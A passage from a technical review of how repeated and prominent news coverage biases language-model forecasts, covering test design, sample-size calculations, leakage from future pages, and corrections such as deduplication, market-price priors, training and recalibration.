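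Rewording is another source of noise. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved results more than rerunning it did. If the high-prominence prompt has even a slightly different introduction, that difference could produce the shift in the forecast or judgment. Using each of several wordings in both conditions prevents this.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, because this changes the model's behaviour and can introduce bias. Reasoning settings also matter. When Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on increasing shares of harmful medical advice, its answers hardly changed until the share reached 90%, but with reasoning switched off they shifted steadily as the share rose. Reasoning might hide a salience effect in the same way, so a test should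 cover both settings if people use both.

### Off-topic text and neutral articles

Five copies of a report make a longer prompt than one copy, and length alone can change an answer. Adding four unrelated articles to the single copy rules this out by making the prompts equally long. But it also dilutes the report, which now fills only a fifth of that prompt and all of the other. A third prompt containing only one copy of the report tests for this smaller problem. If the forecast is the same with and without the unrelated articles, they aren't suppressing the report's effect.

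Suppose the forecast rises with five copies of the demand. The model may be counting the demand five times, or it may respond to any large amount of text about the minister. Replacing four copies with articles about the minister that favour neither outcome keeps the minister prominent without repeating the demand. If the forecast still rises as much, repeating the demand isn't necessary for the increase.

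Neutral articles are hard to write, because a balanced article can still make an unlikely event seem likelier, as section 4 explained. Facts such as the minister's schooling or the history of the ministry work better, because they are equally probable whether the minister leaves or stays. Articles written for a test can also be unnaturally relevant. The filter in Lu and Zhang's system gave their fabricated articles an average relevance of 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine news. Using trimmed passages from real articles reduces this difference.

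### The negated question

Added coverage might only strengthen a model's tendency to answer yes. Section 4 proposed testing for this by asking the question in reverse. Surveys have the same problem, called acquiescence bias, which *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as endorsing an assertion whatever its content. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards yes and others towards no, so researchers have to measure the bias for each model.

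The reversed question needs careful wording. The opposite of "Will the minister resign?" is better worded as "Will the month end without the minister resigning?" than as "Will the minister stay in office?", because a minister who is dismissed neither resigns nor stays. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used a model to reject pairs of questions whose resolution criteria weren't true opposites. The two forecasts in a valid pair should add up to 100%.

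Let L₁ be the change in log-odds on the original question and L₂ the change on the negated one. If the tendency to say yes affects both questions equally, then

change in belief = (L₁ − L₂) / 2

change in tendency to say yes = (L₁ + L₂) / 2

Suppose heavier coverage raises the forecast of a resignation from 20% to 30% and leaves the forecast of no resignation at 80%. In log-odds, L₁ is 0.54 and L₂ is zero, so half of the apparent salience effect (0.27) is a stronger tendency to say yes, and the other half is a higher expectation of a resignation.

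The assumption of equal effects can fail. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared two ways of getting probabilities for statements and their negations. Both leaned towards yes by about the same amount, but in one the lean came mainly from the plain statements, and in the other from the negated ones. A constant lean cancels out here because the formulas use changes in probability. The lean is a problem only if added coverage strengthens it for one wording and not the other. A second pair of differently worded questions can help reveal this.

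### Checking that the evidence stayed fixed

Before running the test, the researcher should have other people or models check that both prompts contain the same evidence. Readers who don't know which version is meant to be prominent can list the facts in each that bear on the question, and the researcher can compare the lists. The readers can also estimate how likely each set of articles would be if the minister were about to resign, and how likely if not. The ratio of the two estimates should be the same for both versions.

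The check can fail because the readers share the bias under test. Someone who has read the same claim five times may sincerely rate the evidence as stronger, and so could a model. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) raise this problem about their own work in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, where gpt-oss-120b both judged documents and made forecasts from them, so it might misread a document the same way in both roles. Their judge gave the same rating as people for 76% of documents, which is good enough for counting bad pages but could miss small differences in evidence. Using a different model as judge and removing duplicates before the readers make their lists both help. But removing duplicates also removes any evidence in the fact that five editors ran the story, so the researcher has to argue separately for how much that fact should count or specify it in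 the prompt.

Readers can agree that two versions look the same even when the versions differ. If ten readers put the likelihood ratio anywhere between 1 and 4, a real difference could easily go unnoticed. The researcher should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then collect enough ratings to rule out a larger one.

A researcher also can't skip the experiment by checking whether the forecasting model can identify copies. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the two sources' records had no effect on its choices on average. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source equally well, but its choice changed every time the records were swapped. A model may likewise correctly identify that five articles share a source and still forecast as if they were independent.

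### How many questions a test needs

The number of questions depends on how large a shift the researcher wants to detect and how much the paired differences vary. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.12 in probability, detecting a mean shift of 0.03 takes 7.84 × 0.0144 / 0.0009, or about 126 questions. Near 50%, both the shift and the standard deviation are about four times as large in log-odds, so the number of questions needed is the same. Detecting a shift of 0.015 would take about 500 questions.

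The 0.12 is an assumption that a researcher should replace with a figure from a pilot. Part of it is rerun noise. Lu and Zhang's reruns changed forecasts by 0.06 on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.075 if the changes follow a bell curve. Averaging several runs of each prompt reduces only this noise. The test would need about 87 questions with five runs per prompt, and still about 77 with unlimited runs, because prominence affects some questions more than others. Five runs of 87 questions also require 870 forecasts, compared with 252 for one run of 126, so reruns are worthwhile only when questions are scarce.

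Interpreting a finding of no effect requires the same calculation. With 126 questions and the assumed spread, the 95% interval extends 2.1 percentage points either side of the mean. A measured shift of zero would therefore rule out an average effect of 3 points, but not one of 1 or 2.

### Questions that share a news event

The formula assumes that each question provides separate information, but six questions about the same scandal don't. They might include whether the minister will resign, whether parliament will hold a confidence vote, and whether the prime minister will reshuffle the cabinet, and they all come with the same articles. If one of those articles has an unusually persuasive paragraph, all six forecasts will move together.

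For groups of m questions whose differences correlate at r, the effective number of questions is

n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If the 126 questions come from 21 events with six questions each, and r is 0.5, the effective number of questions is 126 / 3.5, or 36. The researcher would need 441 questions from about 74 events to reach the intended precision. Adding more questions about the same 21 events would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 42 independent questions.

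Ignoring this makes intervals too narrow. Miller found that on one reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Rewordings of a question cause the same problem, which Kaplan handles by resampling each question together with all its rewordings. For news, the researcher should resample whole events.

In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) collected about 93,000 predictions on 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine. They treated each market as one independent unit, so their effective sample was much smaller than the number of predictions. For the 65 markets about territory, they could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.35 standard deviations, or 4.2 percentage points assuming a standard deviation of 0.12. These 65 markets may not be fully independent, because news of a general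 Russian advance would affect forecasts for several towns at once.

### Tests on ordinary news coverage

Experiments with edited prompts may not reflect how models react to the news they normally find. A researcher can also look for a pattern in forecasts already made, by regressing each forecast's error on the amount of coverage:

outcome − forecast = a + b × log(1 + articles) + c × market price + subject + time remaining + noise

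A negative b means that outcomes fall further short of forecasts as coverage increases, among questions with the same market price, subject and time remaining. The controls matter because political questions get more coverage than most and have their own base rate, and coverage often grows as a deadline approaches. The researcher should count the articles in the prompt as well as those in the archive, because the model receives only the ones in the prompt.

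Outcomes are very noisy because each is either 0 or 1. For events with a 20% chance, their standard deviation is 0.40, over three times the 0.12 assumed above, so a comparable test would need about eleven times as many questions. Comparing forecasts with market prices instead avoids most of this noise. Khandoga and colleagues did this because only 3 of their 65 territorial markets resolved yes. The models' forecasts of Russian gains averaged 2.0 points above the later market price with only basic market data, and 3.4 points above it with English-language news, a map, a price chart and traders' comments. The result held when the questions were inverted, but it doesn't isolate prominence, because the added material also framed the war in a particular way.

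Market prices are an imperfect standard. The same market prices overstated Russian gains by 3.5 points compared with what happened. If traders and models overreact to the same headlines, comparing them will not reveal the overreaction. Coverage and markets also influence each other. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, found that the frequency of news citations of a market's odds was associated much more strongly with the market's existing prominence than with the size of a price move (standardised coefficients of 0.610 and 0.159). Prominent markets probably attract more traders and have more accurate prices, so the price would be a better control for famous subjects than for obscure ones.

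Researchers could avoid some of these problems by studying days when unrelated news crowds out a subject, as Eisensee and Strömberg did in their study of disaster relief. One test would compare forecasts made during a World Cup final or a royal funeral with forecasts on similar questions made in quiet weeks. If articles about the subject fell by 40% and forecasts averaged 2 points lower, the lost coverage would be a plausible cause.

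This method works only if the unrelated event affects forecasts through coverage alone. The event could change the outcome being forecast, for example if a government delays a resignation until after a funeral or announces one during a sports final to avoid attention. Less coverage also usually means fewer facts, so the researcher would have to compare only days on which the remaining articles contained the same facts, or accept that the result combines the effects of prominence and information.

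### Leakage from the future

Tests on past events can be unreliable if a model sees articles from after the forecast date. El Lahib and colleagues searched Google and DuckDuckGo for about 100 pages on each of some 390 resolved questions, using the search engines' own date filters. At least one page contained a major clue from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

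An old page can leak later information if its publisher has updated it or if a sidebar shows new headlines. For example, a 2016 article about North Korean missiles appeared beside a link to a story about a launch in December 2023, which answered the question. An omission can also be a clue, as when a timeline of US–Iranian conflict up to 2025 lists no war in the period the question covers.

On 93 questions from 2025 that had at least one page revealing the answer, gpt-oss-120b's Brier score was 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with pages containing strong or direct leaks. Such leaks can hide overreaction to prominence because events attract more articles once they have happened. Leaked pages then increase the measured coverage of those events and also correctly raise their forecasts, so heavy coverage looks more informative than it was at the time. In a paired experiment, both prompts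 contain the same leak, but a model that already knows the outcome has little reason to change its forecast when copies are added.

Search rankings can also leak information about later events, even if every page is old. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the city's virology institute ranked prominently.

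The safest source is an archive of pages saved before the forecast date. Lu and Zhang dated articles by when a crawler saved them, because the articles' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. When Wang and colleagues added live web pages, they had a model check each page's timing without seeing the question or the answer. A checker that knows the answer could remove a legitimate forecast just because it turned out to be right. The model withheld 16% of the 302,561 pages.

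A model may also have learned the outcome in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tests for this by giving a model only a company's name and a date and asking whether the share price went up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures the model's apparent recall. For the day after Kodak announced a government loan in 2020, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of 0.9999 with no news in the prompt.

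They then check whether the model's forecasts from headlines predict returns better when this measure is higher, and find that they do for dates within the training period but not for dates after it. The model probably remembers heavily covered events best, so memory could make its forecasts look most accurate on the subjects where a salience effect should be strongest. Researchers can avoid this by using only events from at least a few months after the stated training cutoff, since stated cutoffs are unreliable.

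### Why accuracy can miss the shift

A researcher might hope to skip the paired comparison and check whether accuracy falls as coverage rises. If prominence raises every forecast by s, the change in the Brier score is

s² + 2s × (mean forecast − share of events that happened)

If a forecaster's average was right, a shift of 0.03 adds only 0.0009 to the score, which would be almost impossible to detect. If the average was 1.5 percentage points too low, the same shift upward leaves the score unchanged, because the forecasts end up 1.5 points too high. In Khandoga and colleagues' data, squared bias made up only 2% to 9% of the total error, even though news pushed forecasts in a consistent direction. Shifts in opposite directions can also go undetected, as they did when fabricated articles left average accuracy unchanged.

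## What reduces the effect, and what does it cost?

A developer who has measured a salience effect can try to reduce it by changing the articles the model reads, the instructions it receives, the model itself or the forecast it produces. Each correction risks losing useful information, because prominent coverage usually contains some information as well as repetition. Most published tests of these corrections measured other outcomes, such as how many false claims a model accepted or how accurate its forecasts were overall, rather than the salience effect itself.

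### Filtering for relevance

Forecasting systems already drop articles that a model rates as irrelevant, and using more model calls for this step doesn't seem to help. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave five open models the same documents under different filters and scored their answers to factual questions. Rating each document once for relevance raised the models' average accuracy on all three question sets. For Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on questions with conflicting web pages rose from 69.6% to 76.4%. Repeating the ratings, or also rating documents for consistency and conflict, took two to three times as many rating calls and didn't reliably improve accuracy further.

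A relevance filter doesn't remove copies, since five copies of a relevant report are all relevant. One of the more elaborate filters in the study might even favour copies, because it gave extra weight to information that was recent or had majority support. The extra calls would probably be more useful for identifying which articles share a source.

### Keeping one report from each source

Metales and colleagues take reports in order of publication and link each one to any earlier report with similar wording. They then give the model only the earliest report in each linked group.

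Comparing the wording misses rewritten copies, so they added a test based on names, numbers and quotations. A reporter who gathers information independently usually finds another witness or figure, while a rewrite mostly keeps the original ones. The test calculates

novelty = items in the later report that the earlier one lacks / all items in the later report

and treats the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. It caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had reworded and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent pairs. But it caught only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. It also can't distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied", since both contain the same names.

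The researchers tried the filter in a simulated stream of reports, using the detector's measured error rates, and then on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted true and false claims. Each false claim came with about ten copies. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted.

| Test | Model | False, all reports | False, one per chain | True, all reports | True, one per chain |
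|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Llama 3.2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Simulation | phi4 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Simulation | Gemini Flash | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Simulation | Gemini Pro | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Real articles | Llama 3.2 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Real articles | phi4 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

In the simulation, the filter cut acceptance of false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points and acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points. The results on real articles look better partly because the researchers had used the same wording test to find those copied articles. Articles that phi4 had rewritten don't have this problem, and phi4's acceptance of false claims still fell from 67% to 14% on those.

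Llama's acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points on the real articles, a loss of nearly a third. Repetition had led it to accept true claims as well as false ones, so many of the lost answers were probably correct only because the claims had been repeated. A simple rule that accepted every claim with three reports did worse than any of the models. In the simulation, it accepted all the copied false claims and only a quarter of the true ones.

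In forecasting, removing copies also discards the information that other editors chose the story. In section 2's example, that information had a likelihood ratio of 1.25. In a bank run, the number of copies affects the event itself. A system could keep this information by stating beside the remaining report how many outlets carried the story. Gemini Pro overcorrected when a note mentioned a shared source, so a developer should test the statement's wording first. Keeping only the earliest report can also lose a denial added in a later version.

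### Grouping reports and counting them

The method in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* would keep that denial. It keeps one copy of each distinct passage in a group of related articles and gives them to the model as a single record.

The researchers gave four small models the same 160 words, grouped into records in different ways. Splitting text from one source into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points, so grouping too much can do about as much harm as grouping too little.

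Part of this effect came from the extra headings and length of the prompts with more records. When the researchers made the layout and length equal, the effects shrank to between 1 and 13 points, and 12 of the 16 were clearly above zero. In a test with invented products, some effects reversed. Splitting one source's text made it less persuasive to Mistral 7B, and merging four sources made them more persuasive to Qwen3-8B. A developer who uses grouping to control what a model reads still has to measure how that model responds.

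The method also needs someone to supply the groups. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) offers usable criteria for doing so. Reposts, paraphrases and articles that republish the same press release count as one source. Reports on the same event count as separate sources if their authors did their own interviews or measurements. A developer has to apply such criteria to each claim individually.

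Many reports fall between these categories. Two reporters may attend the same briefing and then each phone a different official. Shao and colleagues cite a formula from Clemen and Winkler for the number of independent reports that such a set is worth:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of reports and r is the correlation between their errors. Five reports with r = 0.8 count as 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2 independent reports, and no number of them would count as more than 1.25. If the odds of a resignation start at 1 to 19 (a 5% probability) and one report doubles them, that report alone should raise the forecast to 9.5%, and all five together should raise it to 10.7%.

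The formula assumes normally distributed errors, so it is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. In the problems that Shao and colleagues gave to models, three agreeing reports were equivalent to 1.70 independent ones at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.27 at 0.6, while the formula gives 1.88 and 1.36. Choosing r is a bigger problem, because the correlation between news articles isn't given. With r = 0.4, the same five reports would be equivalent to 1.9 independent ones.

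Telling the model to count each source once is easier, but it can make a good model worse. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction. When the three reports from one source made separate errors, each report deserved full weight, but both models followed the instruction and counted only one. Their mean squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased this distance by 0.030 when the reports made separate errors and reduced it by 0.030 when they shared all their errors. For GPT-6 Luna, it reduced the distance by 0.014 when the errors were separate, although the model followed the instruction on only 165 of 744 problems. Whether the instruction helps depends on the mistakes a model was already making.

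### A separate forecast from each document

A system can also keep articles from reinforcing one another by having the model read them one at a time. Lu and Zhang did this with Qwen and took the median of the resulting forecasts and one made with no article (section 4). On genuine news, the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222, which was still much worse than the 0.159 Qwen achieved with no news.

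The median also discards the evidence that comes from independent reports agreeing. In section 2's example, five independent reports should together raise a forecast from 5% to 63%. A model that read each report separately would answer 9.5% every time, so the median would also be 9.5%.

The loss is greatest when two documents matter only together. Suppose one article reports that any minister who owns shares in a certain bank must resign by Friday, and an old profile mentions that the finance minister owns some. A model that reads both should forecast a resignation with high confidence, but a model that reads only one has little reason to move from 15%, so the median stays near 15%. Giving the model related articles together would preserve such connections but would also let them reinforce one another again.

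This method still counts each copy of an article separately. Suppose three copies of one article each lead to a forecast of 40%, while the forecast with a different article and the forecast with no article are both 15%. The median is 40%. With only one copy, it would be 15%, so copies should be removed first. Combining the forecasts of several agents has the same weakness. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents which share a model family or a search archive may provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

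Neither copy removal nor separate forecasts should serve as a security measure. Both gave only limited protection against deliberate manipulation.

### Starting from a base rate

A model that starts from a base rate and then estimates how far the news should change it may be less likely to base its forecast on coverage alone. Lu and Zhang tested a cautious version of Qwen with instructions of this kind. Its Brier score with news was 0.184, better than the ordinary version's 0.250. But the cautious version also used a stricter relevance filter, which passed on at most half as many articles. The reduction in articles might explain much of the improvement, so the effect of the instructions is unknown. Testing each set of instructions with each filter would separate the two effects.

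The instructions included the statement that most such questions resolve no. This was true of Lu and Zhang's questions, but it would mislead a model on a set where most resolve yes. If 62% of questions resolved yes, as in the test by Wang and colleagues, lowering the average forecast from 0.49 to 0.39 would by itself add about 0.036 to the Brier score. The cautious version also did not reduce the effect of added coverage, since the balanced articles in section 4 raised its average forecast more than the ordinary version's.

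*Hindcast* (2026), a system that replays past prediction markets, prompts a model to state a prior based on the type of question, ignoring the evidence, which comes from Reddit. The model then compares the evidence on each side and adjusts the prior in proportion to the imbalance. If the evidence is weak and balanced, it normally keeps the prior. Asking for the prior in a separate call, before the model has seen any evidence, would be safer than asking it to ignore text in the same prompt. The comparison step still needs a safeguard against duplicates, because a tally can count the same report several times.

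### Starting from a market price

If a prediction market covers the question, its price can serve as the prior. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi markets about whether a company would mention a particular word on its next earnings call. As section 2 described, heavy coverage can help cause such mentions. The model received up to 100 news items and the transcript of the company's previous call.

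| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with no news, transcript or price | 0.264 |
| Model with news | 0.237 |
| Model with news and transcript | 0.199 |
| The same, with the market price as one more fact | 0.167 |
| The same, with instructions to start from the price and update it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% updated forecast | 0.139 |

Given the same information, the model forecast considerably better when the prompt presented the price as a starting point, with its Brier score improving from 0.167 to 0.147. Its forecasts were still slightly worse than the price itself.

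The model's changes were most useful when the market price was nearer 50%. On 70 questions, the updated forecast and the price fell on opposite sides of 50%. The updated forecast was closer to the outcome in 22 of 38 cases where the price was between 50% and 70%, but in 1 of 14 where it was above 70%. Kim and colleagues therefore averaged the two, giving the price a weight of 0.7. If the price is 45% and the model's forecast is 80%, the result is 55.5%. This average beat the market by 0.001, which is very little evidence of an improvement, especially since the 856 questions came from 70 earnings calls.

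Showing a model a market price limits its overreaction partly by replacing its own judgment. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models with market data in their prompts mostly stayed close to the market's probabilities. If traders have overreacted to the same headlines, the model will start from their mistake. Obscure subjects often have no market, or one with too few traders for its price to be very informative.

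### Instructions that failed

Telling a model to ignore repetition is not enough. The warning Schuster and colleagues tested (section 5) was too weak, and small models mostly ignored notes about shared sources. According to Gao and colleagues, earlier researchers found that telling models to be fully rational did little to stop them from projecting recent share returns into the future.

Asking a model for several estimates and averaging them might soften an overreaction. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five weighted estimates in one answer and compared the average with a single estimate. The study tested general biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number, but did not test the effect of news.

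Jhang chose 45 tests in advance, some of which concerned only the single estimates. Eleven showed a clear direction, and only one effect, a deterioration, was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as important. When told that an outcome had happened, gpt-oss-120b should have given it a probability near 100%, but the five-estimate format increased the model's error by about 10 percentage points. On the same test, the format reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about 4 points.

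A later experiment by Jhang suggests that the request for weights itself increases error. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using those weights to average the estimates, instead of counting them equally, changed the same measures by less than 0.1 points. Five estimates in one answer are also a poor substitute for five separate forecasts, because the model generates each estimate with the earlier ones in its context.

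### Training a model to ignore repetition

Because instructions weren't enough, Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without repetition. They used two versions of the model: a fixed "teacher" and a "student" with a small number of adjustable parameters. Each training example was a pair of prompts with two conflicting tables, and one prompt in the pair showed one of the tables twice. Training adjusted the student to minimise

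loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

The teacher always receives the prompt without repetition. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term penalizes changes to the student's ordinary answers. The second moves the student's answer to the repeated prompt towards the teacher's answer to the plain one. For example, if the teacher gives an answer a 60% probability and the student gives it 90% when its table appears twice, the second term moves the student back towards 60%.

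The researchers tested the student model on people, organisations and types of source that it had not seen in training. When a government table conflicted with one that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 percentage points, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table, so training also weakened a response that the researchers wanted to preserve. These results reflect both the training and a prompt that told the model to consider the sources, and they come from one small model choosing between two answers.

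This method doesn't require knowing how events turned out, because the target is the model's own answer without repetition. A developer could apply it to forecasting by pairing a prompt that contains one report with a prompt that contains five copies of it. The trained model would still make any mistake it made with one report, and it might learn to ignore copies even on questions about bank runs.

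Gao and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-32B on correct forecasts. They used about 30,000 examples for the simulated series in section 6, where the best forecast can be calculated exactly. The coefficients that had indicated overreaction moved to between −0.073 and −0.027, and none was still distinguishable from zero. For share prices, where no one knows the best forecast, they trained the model on actual returns from 2001 to 2011. When tested on data from 2016 to 2024, training had changed the model's weight on the latest month's return from 0.39 to −0.12.

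The training cost only a few hundred dollars, but it requires a model with open weights. News questions also have no exact best forecast, so a developer would have to train on outcomes, which are much noisier.

### Correcting the final forecast

A developer who can't change the model can adjust its answers. If the paired test in section 8 shows that copies raise forecasts by a certain amount in log-odds, the correction is

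corrected log-odds = log-odds of the forecast − measured shift

If five copies of a report raise a model's log-odds by 0.40 on average, subtracting 0.40 corrects for the average effect. This lowers a forecast of 40% to 31% (log-odds of −0.41 to −0.81) and a forecast of 90% to 86%.

The correction removes real information if the articles were not copies. Suppose five reporters independently confirm that the minister is in trouble and the model correctly answers 63%. Subtracting 0.40 from the log-odds would lower this to 53%. The system therefore has to detect copies before applying the correction. Even then, an average shift may not suit individual questions. If copies add 0.80 on half of the questions and nothing on the rest, subtracting 0.40 leaves half of the forecasts 0.40 too high and the other half 0.40 too low.

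*Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) uses a broader correction for weekly forecasts of the Nasdaq-100 share index. The correction subtracts the average log-odds of the model's past forecasts and adds the log-odds of the historical base rate. This brings the average forecast to about the base rate and preserves the differences between weeks. If a model's typical forecast is 49% and the base rate is 15%, a forecast of 40% becomes 11%. This would remove upward bias from any cause, but it would also lower correct forecasts in a period when the event had become more common.

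Platt scaling, a common method of recalibration, multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one number and adds another, with both chosen to fit past outcomes. It was the best of the statistical corrections tried in *AIA Forecaster*, where it moved forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. That helps when a model is too cautious, but it makes the error larger if copies have pushed a forecast above 50%. A similar adjustment made a different set of forecasts worse in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), which multiplied their log-odds by a fixed √3, turning 60% into 67%. The Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542, where lower is better, and forecasts for questions and their negations became less consistent.

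Applying the same correction to every forecast leaves their order unchanged, as long as the correction doesn't reverse the scale. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102 but hardly changed how well they ranked the cases. If heavy coverage has made a model rate a famous minister's resignation as more likely than an obscure minister's, this kind of correction can't switch their order.

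A correction that depends on coverage could reduce the effect. Murphy fits a separate log-odds adjustment for each source of questions, because the model was overconfident on some sources and underconfident on others. A developer could similarly fit a separate adjustment for each number of detected copies, given enough resolved questions at each level. Murphy warns that such results can look too good if forecasts about the same question appear in both the fitting and the test data. With news, the developer should put all questions about the same event in only one of the two datasets.
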